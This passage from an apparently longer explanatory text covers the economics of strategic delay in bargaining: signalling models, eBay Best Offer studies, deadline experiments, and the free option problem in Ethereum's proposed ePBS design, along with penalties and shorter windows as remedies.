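All these tactics involve a single surplus, but when two parties expect to bargain over something else later, one of them can lose its leverage by agreeing early. Acharya and Ortner (2012), in *Delays and Partial Agreements in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, give the example of an economics department with two posts to fill. A candidate for the first appeals to everyone, but most of all to the political economists, who need the theorists' support to hire her. The theorists would like a promise of support in return when a candidate they prefer comes along. But once the first candidate has the job, the political economists have no reason to keep that promise and can push for another candidate of their own. The theorists may therefore withhold their support until their own candidate appears, even though the first may take a job elsewhere while they wait.

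Suppose the first issue is worth 10 to Anna and 2 to Ben, and the second is worth 2 to Anna and 10 to Ben. The parties can divide either issue in any proportion, and only the first is on the table now. If they settle it today, they will split the second equally when it arrives, which will bring Anna 1 and Ben 5. If they wait and bargain over both together, Anna can take all of the first and Ben all of the second, so each gets 10. (This assumes that they can make offers quickly once both issues are on the table.)

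Let d be the fraction of a payoff's value that survives the wait. Waiting is worth 10d to each of them today. If Anna gets a share x of the first issue now, both prefer an early agreement only if

10x + d ≥ 10d and 2(1 − x) + 5d ≥ 10d.

Anna therefore needs x to be at least 0.9d, and Ben needs 1 − x to be at least 2.5d. Both conditions can hold only if 3.4d is no more than 1, so d can be at most 0.29. Anna and Ben will wait unless the delay destroys at least 71 per cent of the value.

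If each party valued the less important issue at 8 instead of 2, they would wait only if the delay reduced the value of what they received by less than about 18 per cent. If each issue were worth the same to both parties, they would never wait, because trading one for the other would gain them nothing. Acharya and Ortner likewise find that delay is more likely when the parties' priorities differ more, when they are more patient and when the second issue is likely to arrive soon.

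Linking two issues can help one side at the other's expense. Schelling describes two projects that each cost 3 and are worth 2 to A and 4 to B. Either person can carry out a project alone, but they can't share its cost or pay each other. If they discuss the projects separately, B carries out both, because A would lose by carrying out either. B gains 2 in total, and A gains 4 at no cost. If B can link the projects and credibly threaten to abandon both unless A carries out one, A agrees. B's gain rises to 5 and A's falls to 1. B therefore has a reason to wait until both projects are on the agenda, while A would prefer to settle the first one now.

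Anna and Ben could avoid most of the delay if they could settle part of the first issue and leave the rest open. Acharya and Ortner show that parties who can do this either settle each issue as soon as it arises or agree on part of the first and keep the rest to trade when the second arrives. Ben holds back only because Anna cannot commit today to what she will accept later, so they would have no reason to wait if they could sign a binding agreement about the second issue in advance.

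## Delay as a signal, and agreement at the deadline

A bargainer who has made no commitment can still gain by holding out, because the other side may conclude from the delay that he does not need the deal much. This can work even if the asset's value is fixed and no new information will arrive. In the house sale with an investor, for example, a buyer who placed a low value on the house proved it by waiting longer than a high-value buyer would have.

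A second example shows how long such a wait has to be. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $100 for a camera, which is worth $200 to a keen buyer and $160 to a reluctant one. If she knew which buyer she faced, the two of them would split the gain equally, at a price of $150 for the keen buyer or $130 for the reluctant one.

Suppose she charges $150 to a buyer who agrees at once and $130 to one who first stays silent for long enough. Let d be the fraction of a gain's value that remains after the silence. The keen buyer gains $50 by agreeing at once and $70 × d by waiting, so he agrees at once if d is at most 0.71. The reluctant buyer gains $10 by agreeing at once and $30 × d by waiting, so he waits if d is at least 0.33. The reluctant buyer chooses the shortest silence that a keen buyer would not copy, after which a gain keeps 71 per cent of its value.

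In general, if the two buyers' values are H and L, and the prices are p_H for an immediate deal and p_L after a silence, both conditions hold when

(L − p_H)/(L − p_L) ≤ d ≤ (H − p_H)/(H − p_L).

The right-hand side keeps the keen buyer from imitating the reluctant one. It is always larger than the left-hand side because the same price cut is a smaller share of the keen buyer's gain than of the reluctant buyer's. The keen buyer also loses more dollars than the reluctant buyer from the same wait, a difference economists call the single-crossing property.

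*Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Admati and Perry, 1987) models delay as a signal of how keen a buyer is. The delay persists even when the players can make offers very quickly, because its length depends on how much a keen buyer could gain by pretending to be less keen. A low offer would be weaker evidence than a long silence, since keen buyers can copy it more easily.

### Why a signal has to be expensive

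If the only cost of waiting were interest at 5 per cent a year, the reluctant buyer would have to stay silent for nearly seven years. Silence is useful in an ordinary sale only if he stands to lose more than that by waiting. If there is a 1 per cent chance each hour that somebody else buys the camera, the reluctant buyer has to wait about 34 hours. If the chance is 2 per cent, 17 hours are enough.

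The reluctant buyer loses 29 per cent of his later gain in all three cases. When waiting costs less, he only waits longer, but an option holder benefits. Under the square-root rule, halving the hourly cost doubles the most a party can gain by waiting for news. If waiting cost nothing, the option would be worth most, but silence would not show that a buyer was reluctant, because a keen buyer could stay silent just as long.

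For delay to work as a signal, the seller must also notice it and believe that the buyer chose it. If she thinks he was asleep, she learns nothing about his value, but he could still have used the time to watch the market.

### When both sides have something to hide

When the seller also has a private value, both parties have a reason to keep quiet. Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (1992) extends Admati and Perry's model to this case. Either trader may make the first offer. Both wait at first, and each becomes more pessimistic as time passes, because a trader who expected a large gain would already have made an offer.

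Eventually, either the two traders realise that they have nothing to gain from trading, or one of them makes an offer. The timing of that offer reveals the value of the trader who makes it. The other trader then either accepts at once or waits before making a counteroffer, which the first trader accepts immediately.

Suppose the seller speaks first, revealing that the camera is worth $100 to her, and asks for $150. If the traders can exchange offers quickly, a buyer with a value of $200 is just willing to accept. A buyer with a lower value B waits until a gain has kept only a fraction

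(B − 100)/(200 − 100)

of its value. With a value of $160, he waits until 60 per cent is left and then offers $130. In the two-buyer example he could stop at 71 per cent. Here he has to wait longer because buyers with values between $160 and $200 might also imitate him.

Cramton begins the article with a 1969 news report from Panmunjom, in Korea. An American general was waiting for his North Korean counterpart to propose a recess, and the two sat with folded arms for four and a half hours without speaking. The anecdote fits the opening phase of the model, although the generals may have had other reasons for refusing to speak first.

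Cramton acknowledges that the equilibrium is only one of a continuum. It also requires that a trader who has made an offer cannot improve it until the other replies, the same rule that left Cramton's model with bargaining costs open to criticism. And it predicts that two traders always reach a deal if there is anything to gain. But Freyberger and Larsen (2025), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, estimate that for the median product on eBay, 37 per cent of negotiations fail even when the buyer values the good more than the seller does.

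### Slow counteroffers on eBay

eBay's Best Offer feature lets a buyer propose less than the list price. The seller can accept, refuse or make a counteroffer, and the buyer then has the same choices. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, released data on more than 25 million listings that attracted such offers. At the time, each side could make up to three offers, and each offer lapsed after 48 hours. Backus and colleagues found that patient buyers, whom they identified by their choice of slower shipping, tended to pay less.

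Fong and Waisman (2025), in *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, used the same data to measure what happens when one side responds slowly. They looked at 7.5 million first counteroffers by sellers and 1.9 million by buyers. Sellers took 5.4 hours on average to respond and buyers took 6.1, but half of all counteroffers came within about an hour and a half.

Comparing fast and slow negotiations could be misleading. For example, photographs that show scratches on a camera might make the seller hesitate and the buyer lose interest, even if the delay itself had no effect. Fong and Waisman therefore used each person's delay in an earlier negotiation, with a different opponent and over a different item, to predict the current delay. A seller who is travelling this week may be slow to answer everybody, but the current buyer doesn't know about the trip and can react only to the slow reply.

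This method assumes that whatever made the seller slow last time affects the current buyer only through the seller's current behaviour. That could fail if, for example, she has just come into money and cares less about selling anything. Fong and Waisman reduce the problem by comparing each seller with herself at other times, and their results change little when the earlier item comes from a different product category. The method can't cover people in their first negotiation, and it leaves out three quarters of the buyers who made counteroffers.

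The table shows the effects that they attribute to doubling the delay, in percentage points, with the average rate in brackets.

| Outcome | Seller is slower | Buyer is slower |
|---|---|---|
| Other side makes a counteroffer | −1.7 (26%) | −2.1 (48%) |
| Other side accepts | −0.4 (15%) | +1.3 (28%) |
| Other side refuses | +1.9 (56%) | +0.7 (23%) |
| They eventually trade | −1.3 (30%) | no clear effect (48%) |

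These numbers are the coefficients on the natural logarithm of delay, so they measure the effect of making the delay about 2.7 times as long. Doubling the delay would have about 70 per cent of that effect.

A slow seller who does sell gets about $0.74 more, relative to the buyer's first offer, but that rarely makes up for the lost sales. On these figures, delay lowers her expected gain if selling to this buyer is worth more than about $16 to her.

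On average, neither the chance of a sale nor the price clearly changes when the buyer is slow, because although the seller accepts more often, she also refuses more often, and there are fewer further rounds in which they could still agree. For goods listed below $29, the chance of a sale falls by about 3.5 percentage points when the buyer is slow, with no clear increase in acceptances.

Fong and Waisman attribute the difference between buyers and sellers to their alternatives. After a delay, another counteroffer looks less promising to both. For most buyers, the best alternative is to look for a similar item elsewhere, while a seller may not find another buyer soon and would rather accept the offer. The data do not include people's actual alternatives, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

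### Is the delay really a signal?

Some of the eBay evidence fits signalling theory. Sellers take longer when their list price is high compared with similar goods, and buyers take longer when their first offer was low. Delays of more than six hours also have a smaller effect if the original offer arrived between midnight and 5 a.m., when the other side could attribute the delay to sleep. In Kellogg Insight's *In Price Negotiations, Every Second Counts* (2026), Fong says that "if you see a person delaying, you assume they don't care as much".

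Cramton's model fits the eBay data only loosely, however. In the model, successful negotiations need at most two offers, but 13.7 per cent of those on eBay took three or more. The interest lost over a few hours is also far too small to keep a keen buyer from imitating a reluctant one. Fong and Waisman suggest that risk aversion or private deadlines could instead be what discourages waiting, and they note that a long silence might reveal patience or bargaining power in general.

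Their method measures how people react to delays with causes such as a busy week, which are unrelated to what the item is worth to the slow party. It can therefore show that people respond to delay as if it signaled that value, but it can't show that slow parties intend it as a signal.

Laboratory results are mixed. According to Fong and Waisman's survey, a 2001 experiment by Joydeep Srivastava rejected the signalling explanation, while a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues found that people used delay strategically when they knew the other side would see it.

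### Slow refusals on eBay

People may also be slow because they find a decision difficult. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* (Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich, 2025) starts from a psychological model in which a person gathers evidence for and against an offer until one side is strong enough. In this model, a seller rejects a terrible offer quickly but takes much longer over one just below what she would accept, so a slow refusal reveals that the offer was close to acceptable.

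They tested this on 1.02 million eBay exchanges from the same data. As offers rose from almost nothing to 70 per cent of the list price, the median time to refuse rose from 1.3 to 1.8 hours. As offers rose from 20 to 100 per cent, the median time to accept fell from 2 to 0.8 hours. Sellers who had been slow to refuse a first offer were also more likely to accept the buyer's second offer, even after allowing for its size.

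Since attractive goods might draw both high offers and unusual sellers, Cotet and colleagues also ran an experiment. They made 3,586 offers of varying size on trading cards worth about $10 to $20. Sellers again accepted high offers faster, by almost exactly the same amount as in the larger dataset. The effect on refusals was similar in size, but with only 644 refusals it was not statistically significant unless they also counted expired offers.

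Suppose a seller takes a day to refuse $120 for her camera. If the delay is a signal, she has little need to sell, and the buyer should raise his offer a lot or give up. If she delayed because she found the decision difficult, $125 may be enough.

The two studies conflict less over counteroffers. In the eBay data, Cotet and colleagues found that sellers took a median of 1.46 hours to counter the lowest offers and 0.54 hours to counter the highest. A slow counteroffer therefore suggests a poor offer, as Fong and Waisman would expect. However, this pattern did not reappear in the experiment.

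The conflict is sharper over outright refusals. A seller who values her camera highly should refuse slowly if she is using delay as a signal, but quickly if she finds the decision easy. Sellers accept second offers more often after slow refusals, which supports the second explanation. Yet buyers are less likely to make another offer after a slow refusal. Both studies therefore find that slow responses make buyers more likely to leave, but Cotet and colleagues' results imply that many of these buyers leave too soon.

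Why these buyers leave is unclear. Cotet and colleagues considered whether they go to other sellers, pay the list price to avoid further delay or lose interest in an impulse purchase, and found little support for any of these explanations. Only about a tenth of buyers make a second offer, so those who do may be unusually determined.

Sellers on eBay also make little use of the option to wait for a better offer during the 48-hour window. Only 0.13 per cent of acceptances came in the final hour, although a seller waiting for a better offer would accept near the end if none came. For offers between 60 and 90 per cent of the list price, sellers who had already waited longer without another offer were less likely to accept, whereas one would expect them to be more likely to accept if they were waiting for a rival buyer.

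### Waiting to make the last offer

On eBay, a buyer whose offer lapses can usually make another or pay the list price. Other negotiations have a shared deadline, such as a trial date or the expiry of a union contract, and many agreements come just before it. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites a sample of civil cases in which 70 per cent of settlements came in the last 30 days before the trial and 13 per cent on the day itself.

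One explanation for agreement at the deadline is that each side wants to make the last offer, which the other has to accept or get nothing. A party can therefore gain by waiting even if the surplus is fixed and neither side has anything to signal. Waiting should involve little loss, as with an option, but its purpose here is to leave the other side no time to reply.

If both sides could time their last offers perfectly, each would wait until the final instant. In Ma and Manove's model, random transmission delays make waiting risky. Suppose a message takes between 0 and 10 minutes, with all times equally likely. An offer sent with 2 minutes left has only a 20 per cent chance of arriving before the deadline. One sent with 8 minutes left has an 80 per cent chance, but the other side may have time to make a counteroffer. If the offer arrives with 4 minutes left, a counteroffer has a 40 per cent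 chance of getting through, so the first side may have to offer up to 40 per cent of the surplus to prevent one.

In equilibrium, neither party has a lasting advantage, so the expected division is close to equal even though agreements come late.

### Deadlines in the laboratory

In experiments by Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker in 1988, people bargained freely until a deadline, and a large share of agreements were reached just before it. Gneezy and colleagues report that the timing of agreements varied much less with the experimental conditions than their terms did. However, such experiments can't easily show whether people were trying to make the last offer.

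A simple ultimatum game wouldn't show the effect of a deadline either. In that game, one player proposes a division and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing, so in theory the proposer gets almost everything with or without a deadline. Gneezy and colleagues therefore designed a "reverse ultimatum game", in which a deadline would, in theory, change which player gets almost everything.

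A proposer and a responder divide 25 tokens, worth 5 cents each. If the responder refuses an offer, the proposer must either raise it by at least one token or end the game, which leaves both with nothing. The proposer may not offer all 25. Without a deadline, a selfish proposer always prefers raising the offer to getting nothing, so the responder can keep refusing until he gets 24. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last second and offer one token.

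Ninety-six people, mostly Boston-area university students, took part. Each played 25 games with changing partners, under one of three conditions. The table gives the results in tokens. The last two rows count a failed game as zero for both players.

| | No deadline | Three minutes | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder's average when they agreed | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Games that ended in agreement | 87% | 80% | 78% |
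| Proposer's average over all games | 10.2 | 10.8 | 11.3 |
| Responder's average over all games | 11.7 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

The deadline moved the division in the predicted direction, but only by two or three tokens. It also caused more failures, so proposers gained about one token at most, while responders lost between two and four.

Timing changed far more. Without a deadline, 42 per cent of agreements came in the first 40 seconds. With a three-minute deadline, 76 per cent came in the last 20 seconds, and with a one-minute deadline, 88 per cent came in the last 10 seconds. The proposer's final offer came about a minute later on average with the three-minute deadline than with none, though the players plainly did not need that time to reach an agreement.

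Both players knew the number of tokens, which never changed, so the proposers were not waiting for news about their value. Responders usually accepted within seconds of the last offer, which also suggests that the proposers, not the responders, were holding back.

Fairness seems to explain why the results were so moderate. Without a deadline, proposers ended the game after about a fifth of refusals of 13 tokens, although they would have kept 11 by offering 14. A responder who refused 13 in the hope of 14 could therefore expect only about 11.3. Even so, proposers gained more from the deadline when they could turn to a second responder. With two responders and a three-minute deadline, accepted offers averaged 8.5 tokens and fell to 7.1 in the last five games. Only one of those 225 games ended without agreement.

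### Private information before a deadline

A deadline can also delay agreement when the seller makes every offer. Suppose a licence costs her nothing to supply, and the buyer values it at anything from £0 to £1,000, with all values equally likely. She can name a price now and another at the deadline, but she can't commit to the second in advance.

If the seller learns from a refusal that the buyer's value is below some amount, her best final price is half that amount. Buyers foresee the cut, so some whose values exceed the first price still wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, she asks £465 now and £423 at the deadline. Only 15 per cent of buyers accept at once, 42 per cent accept at the deadline and the rest never buy. With a discount factor of 0.5, she asks £450 and then £300, and 40 per cent accept at once while 30 per cent accept at the deadline. Agreements therefore shift towards the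 deadline when waiting reduces the value of a deal less.

Fuchs and Skrzypacz have studied a seller who gradually cuts her price, both when a second buyer may arrive and when there is a fixed deadline. In the deadline model, if she can change her price as often as she likes, a few buyers accept at a time as the price falls, and then a group accepts all at once at the deadline.

The private information can be about whether a bargainer is obstinate, rather than about values. In *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016), rational bargainers again imitate obstinate ones, who never lower their demands. Bargainers are also unsure exactly when the deadline will arrive, so they risk losing the deal by holding out. Agreements then come mostly at the very start or just before the deadline.

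### A bargainer who has lost track of time

Bargaining power at the deadline depends on the other side knowing that the deadline has arrived. In *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal*, one player makes every offer, and the other, the absentminded respondent, doesn't know the date or what has happened so far. The proposer can suggest an equal split or ask for three quarters. A respondent with a normal memory would accept the greedy offer immediately, since he could expect nothing better later.

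An absentminded respondent might refuse it in the hope that it is still early and a fair offer will follow. The most interesting equilibrium involves chance on both sides. In the last period, the proposer can get half for certain with a fair offer, or three quarters with a greedy offer if he accepts. She is indifferent if he accepts greedy offers with a probability p such that

p × 3/4 = 1/2,

so p is 2/3. Before the last period, she always makes the greedy offer, because she can still try again if he refuses. There is therefore a one in three chance of delay, however patient the players are and however distant the deadline, provided they are patient enough for this equilibrium to exist.

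With two periods and no discounting, the proposer makes another greedy offer in the last period with 60 per cent probability. Two thirds of negotiations reach agreement in the first period, 27 per cent reach it in the second and 7 per cent fail. The confusion that gives the respondent his bargaining power therefore also prevents some agreements.

In the model's equilibrium with delay, more deals come in the first period than in any other. Wittbrodt, who developed the model, describes deals as most frequent just before the deadline, but the model's formulas do not imply this. The chance of agreement among the pairs still bargaining does rise at the end, in this example from 67 to 80 per cent.

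The result also depends on restricting the proposer to a few possible offers. If she can propose any division and the players are even slightly impatient, the respondent will accept slightly less than the fair offer he hopes to get later. She can undercut every fair offer this way, so the delay disappears. The model therefore suits dividing a few indivisible assets better than haggling over money.

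## Shortening the window or charging for it

A party that can wait before completing a deal often pays nothing for that option. The other side, or whoever writes the rules, can shorten the window or charge for the option. The charge can be a *premium*, which the holder pays whether or not it withdraws, or a *penalty*, which it pays only if it withdraws. The holder may also have to post *collateral*, a deposit that ensures there is money to pay a penalty.

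An earlier swap example shows how these remedies differ. Bob's coins are worth 100 to him at the start and always worth 6 more to Alice, who has agreed to pay 103. The coins' value then changes twice, rising or falling by 4 each time. Suppose Bob has locked his coins and only Alice can still withdraw.

| Rule | Alice withdraws | Bob's average gain | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| She decides after both changes | 25% | 0.25 | 4.25 |
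| She decides after one change | 50% | −0.50 | 3.50 |
| She decides at once | never | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| After both changes, premium of 2 | 25% | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| After both changes, penalty of 2 | 25% | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| After both changes, penalty of 6 | never | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The premium compensates Bob, but Alice withdraws just as often, because she has already paid it by the time she decides. A penalty of 2 is too small to change her decision, since she would lose 5 by completing the swap after two falls. A penalty of 6 makes her complete the swap every time. She never pays it, but it still costs her 1.25 on average because she has to buy after two falls. Bob gains more than she loses, because the coins always go to the person who values them more.

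A shorter window always makes the option less valuable to Alice, but here it also makes her withdraw more often. After one fall the coins are worth 102 to her, so she withdraws, although half the time their value would have recovered.

A heavy penalty for withdrawing does harm if the deal may turn bad. If the coins became useless to Alice, she and Bob would be better off in total if she left, and a penalty equal to Bob's loss would let her do so.

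### A builder's eight seconds

The best measurements of an unpaid option come from Ethereum, which can add one block of transactions in each 12-second *slot*. For each slot, one member of the network, the *proposer*, has the right to propose the block. Most proposers buy the contents from specialist *builders*, who bid against one another. Companies called relays currently hold the contents until the proposer commits to a bid, so both sides have to trust the relay. *From PBS to ePBS* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that five relays accounted for over 90 per cent of block production by July 2026.

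*EIP-7732* (D'Amato, Flaig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do without relays, and developers plan to include it in an upgrade called Glamsterdam. The proposer commits to a builder's block at the start of the slot, and the builder publishes the contents some seconds later. The network takes the bid from the builder's deposit. The builder owes the bid even if it publishes nothing, as long as enough of the network has voted for the proposer's part of the block. If the contents don't appear in time, the slot stays empty and none of the block's transactions take place.

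The builder can therefore make a trade and then cancel it. Suppose its block includes a purchase of ether on a *decentralised exchange*, a market that runs on Ethereum. The builder watches the price on Binance, an ordinary exchange. If the price rises, the builder publishes the block and sells the ether at a profit, but if the price falls far enough, it withholds the block and the purchase never happens.

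*The Free Option Problem of ePBS* (Mazorra, Öz and colleagues, 2025) studies a version with two deadlines. Transactions are due 4 seconds into the slot, and *blobs*, large packages of data that other networks store on Ethereum, are due at 10 seconds. A builder can publish the transactions on time but invalidate the block by withholding a blob of its own. Blobs take about 2 seconds to spread, so the builder can wait about 8 seconds before deciding whether to release it.

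An earlier forum post, *The Free Option Problem in ePBS*, used prices from 21 July 2025 to value the right to cancel a $1 million ether trade after 8 seconds. The average value was about $117. The square-root rule gives $121 at a volatility of 60 per cent a year. At 5 per cent interest, tying up $1 million for 8 seconds costs about one cent, so neither discounting nor lock-up cost gives the builder any reason to hurry.

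Unlike Alice, the builder can also choose how much to trade. In the simplest version of the model of Mazorra and colleagues, the builder earns nothing else from the block, and both exchanges start with the same price. Let y be the value of the ether it buys, r the change in the market price before it has to decide, and L the value of the ether available on the decentralised exchange. A larger purchase drives up the price, which costs the builder about y²/L. If it publishes the block, its profit is

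ry − y²/L,

and it publishes only if this is positive. If r follows a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the best purchase is

y ≈ 0.61σL.

The same equations imply that the builder withholds about 73 per cent of its blocks, because a small price rise doesn't cover the extra cost of its purchase. It gains about 0.10σ²L on average. If the exchange holds $100 million of ether and volatility is 60 per cent a year, the builder buys about $18,000 of ether and gains less than $1 on average, before trading fees. If volatility is ten times higher, it buys ten times as much and gains a hundred times as much.

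The gain depends on σ², so it grows in proportion to the length of the window. Under the square-root rule, cutting the window from 8 seconds to 2 seconds halves the value of an option on a fixed amount. In this model, the same cut removes three quarters of the value, because the builder also buys less.

Real blocks contain other transactions that pay fees. A builder loses those fees if it withholds its block, so it withholds only when its trading loss would be larger. Mazorra and colleagues point out that the profits builders make from ordinary users' transactions also give them a reason to publish. Many developers are trying to reduce those profits, which would weaken that reason.

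### Why the bid doesn't solve the problem

The builder's bid works like an option premium, because the builder owes it whether or not it publishes the block. The designers had already made this point in *Free option problem*, a short note that Mazorra and colleagues date to 2024. According to the note, the bid may be far smaller than what the builder saves by withholding the block. If all builders took the option into account, competition would push their bids up to roughly the option's value, but they would withhold blocks just as often.

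On Ethereum, the premium also goes to the wrong people. The proposer receives the bid, but the loss falls on people who supply assets to decentralised exchanges and on users whose transactions have to wait for another block. In a swap, Bob would receive the premium for the option he grants.

A sceptic in the forum thread argued that withholding would rarely be profitable. By the sceptic's figures, the median bid is about 0.06 per cent of the amount traded and the median profit after paying it is 0.03 per cent, while prices typically move by less than 0.01 per cent in the time available. Since the builder pays the bid whether or not it withholds, it would gain by withholding only if its trade lost more than the block's income, or about 0.09 per cent of the amount traded. Prices seldom move that far in a few seconds, but a median is a poor guide to the days when they move sharply.

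### How often withholding would have paid

Mazorra and colleagues looked at 1.88 million blocks from January 2024 to early March 2025. Each contained at least one trade by one of 23 large firms that exploit price differences between decentralised exchanges and Binance. The researchers valued each block's trades at Binance prices up to 8 seconds later and checked whether the builder would have done better by cancelling the whole block.

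In one block built by a company called Titan, fees and payments came to 0.066 ether, almost half from such trades. The price of ether then fell, and the block became unprofitable after about 3.5 seconds. After 8 seconds it had lost 0.064 ether. With a 2-second window, Titan would have published the block.

Withholding would have been profitable in 0.82 per cent of the blocks. On 4 March 2025, a day of large price moves, it would have been profitable in about 6 per cent. The gains were even more concentrated. The median daily total gain was 0.84 ether, but on each of the four most extreme days it was more than 40 ether. On 5 August 2024, seven blocks accounted for over half of the day's total.

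The rate also varied between builders. It was 0.66 per cent for Titan and 0.75 per cent for its larger rival beaverbuild, both of which earn most of their fees from other transactions. It was 23 per cent for gigabuilder, a tiny builder that got 85 per cent of its block value from trades between exchanges. This fits the theory, since gigabuilder had few other fees to lose.

These builders had no option when they made their blocks. If they had, they would have made larger trades, including some that would lose money without the option, so the figures probably understate the problem. But the figures can also overstate it, because a firm that buys a large amount of ether on a decentralised exchange usually sells it on Binance, which can push down the Binance price. Mazorra and colleagues think this explains several of the largest gains on 3 February 2025. The sample also covers only about 60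 per cent of the slots in the period, so 0.82 per cent is not the rate for all blocks.

These figures overstate how attractive repeated withholding would be. If one slot stays empty, many of its transactions move to the next block, so that block's builder has more fees to lose by withholding. Allowing for this, Mazorra and colleagues find that the rate after an empty slot drops from 0.82 to 0.3 per cent.

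### Fewer seconds or a fine

Mazorra and colleagues then repeated the calculation with shorter windows and with fixed penalties. The table shows how much each change would have reduced the share of blocks in which withholding was profitable. The last two columns cover the four most extreme days, with the rates averaged and the gains summed.

| Remedy | Cut in rate, whole period | Cut in rate, extreme days | Cut in builders' gains, extreme days |
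|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | over 33% | 23% | 43% |
| 4 seconds | over 50% | 48% | 64% |
| 2 seconds | over 77% | 74% | 89% |
| 0.075 ether | about 75% | 62% | 22% |
| 0.15 ether | 83% | 76% | 34% |
| 0.5 ether | 87% | 91% | 58% |

Over the whole period, a penalty of 0.075 ether reduces the rate about as much as a 2-second window. But on the extreme days it removes only 22 per cent of the builders' gains, compared with 89 per cent for the shorter window. The penalty deters only builders that would save less than 0.075 ether by withholding, so one that would save 5 ether still withholds. A shorter window reduces the large savings too, because the price has less time to move.

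The better remedy depends on whose losses matter more. Users waiting for a transaction want few empty slots, which a penalty achieves. People who supply assets to decentralised exchanges care about the size of the trades that builders cancel, so a shorter window helps them more.

The main drawback of a shorter window is lower capacity, because the network has less time to spread data and check transactions. One idea was to set deadlines between 3.6 and 9 seconds, with earlier deadlines for smaller blocks. *Why a Variable Payload Deadline Only Helps by ~6%* explains that this could raise capacity by about 6 per cent at best. Most blocks are small, so their deadlines would be close to 3.6 seconds, and they might have less time to spread than they do today.

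A builder may also regain some of the time. A newer method of distributing blobs would let it send out most of the pieces early and hold back just enough to keep the blob unreadable. The last pieces would then need about 0.4 seconds to spread instead of 2, plus some time to reassemble the blob.

The deadlines have changed since the study. A June 2026 version of Ethereum's *Gloas -- Honest Validator* makes both transactions and blobs due 9 seconds into the slot, three quarters of the way through. If the last piece takes 2 seconds to spread, the builder has about 7 seconds to decide. The transaction deadline may change again, since *glamsterdam devnet 7*, a plan for a later test network, lists another change to it.

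In early December 2026, developers had scheduled the upgrade for 15 December on Hoodi, a public test network, but had not decided when it would reach the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026). Chowdhary (2026), in *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*, gives the same test date. Nobody has yet observed how builders behave when they have the option and real money is at stake.

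### A penalty that rises after each failure

A fixed penalty is too high on quiet days and too low on volatile ones. Linking it to the builder's bid would help only a little, because bids are a poor guide to the option's value. It would also give builders and proposers a reason to agree on a low official bid and pay the rest privately.

*Dynamic Penalties for ePBS*, a proposal that Mazorra helped to write, instead adjusts the penalty after every slot. The penalty rises by 0.02 ether when a builder fails to publish and falls by 0.0001 ether when one succeeds. One failure therefore takes 200 successes to cancel out, so the penalty keeps rising if more than about 0.5 per cent of blocks fail. On the same historical data, this rule reduced withholding to 0.3 per cent of blocks, with an average penalty of 0.03 ether and a maximum of 0.47.

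Builders who fail by accident also pay, though usually little. Every builder has to lock up enough money to cover its bid and any penalties, which is a new requirement. *EIP-7732* lets a builder start with a deposit as small as 1 ether, so a large penalty could keep small builders out. The network destroys the money it collects, so the people harmed by the cancelled trades get no compensation.

The rule also partly charges the wrong builder. The first builder to withhold a block after a long quiet period pays very little, even if it saves a large sum by doing so, and the next one to fail pays the increased charge. Even according to the proposal, withholding would still be profitable in the most extreme cases, when an empty slot does the most damage.

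Its supporters presented the idea to other developers at *EIP-7732 Breakout Room Call #28, December 5, 2025* (2025). Participants also discussed a different plan, under which proposers would pay when a builder failed to deliver. One of the designers objected that a software bug could then cost proposers part of their deposits. *ePBS Testing Scenarios (EIP-7732 / Gloas)*, a test plan based on the April 2026 rules, lists only lost opportunities and damage to the builder's reputation as consequences of withholding, and no penalty.

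### Whether to remove the option altogether

A reply posted under *The Free Option Problem in ePBS* defends the design. Blobs only have to spread through the network, while transactions also need checking, so an efficient system sets a later deadline for blobs. Any system that does this lets builders withhold their blobs. On this view, the higher capacity justifies giving builders that option.

The reply also argues that other members of the network could spot a builder preparing to withhold, because its block would have to include a blob that nobody else had seen. Traders who send their transactions privately to builders would lose most from missing blocks and could switch to other builders. That threat should deter large builders, but it's weaker against a trader who sets up a builder for a single promising bet and needs nobody else's transactions. Proposers could refuse to deal with known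 offenders, but each proposer would earn more by accepting the offenders' bids.

Two other proposals would take the choice away from the builder. *7732*, a note on late commitment, suggests that the proposer commit to the contents later in the slot, just before the builder has to publish them. The builder would then have almost no time to watch prices, but both sides would again have to trust relays. The developers of Shutter, an encryption system, suggested in the forum thread that builders send an encrypted copy of the block when they commit. If a builder then published nothing, a committee could decrypt the copy. The developers expect this to add a few hundred milliseconds at most, but everyone would have to trust the committee not to read blocks early.

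Even without these changes, the reform gives the proposer an option too. A relay currently shows builders the highest bid so far, and builders don't know exactly when the auction will end. Under the new system, as Liu and colleagues explain, a proposer can look at the early bids, show some of them to other builders and wait for higher ones. Builders expect this and bid less at first. The proposer may end up with less money than if it could commit to accepting the best early bid, much like the seller who can't promise not to cut her price. Waiting also makes the network less likely to accept the proposer's block.

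### Deposits that need protecting too

Ethereum can take a penalty from a builder's deposit because it can detect whether the builder has published. A penalty is harder to collect in a swap because neither blockchain can detect what happens on the other.

Han and colleagues proposed two kinds of payment for swaps. If Alice wants an option, she pays Bob a premium, which he keeps whatever she decides. If she only wants to exchange currencies, she makes a deposit, which she gets back if she completes the swap. The deposit has to be large to keep her from withdrawing. Suppose she has a day to decide, the swap would gain her nothing at today's price, and Bob's coins have a volatility of 60 per cent a year. Without a deposit, she has a 50 per cent chance of wanting to withdraw. A deposit of 1 per cent of the swap's value reduces this to about 37 per cent, a deposit of 5 per cent to about 6 per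 cent, and a deposit of 10 per cent to almost zero.

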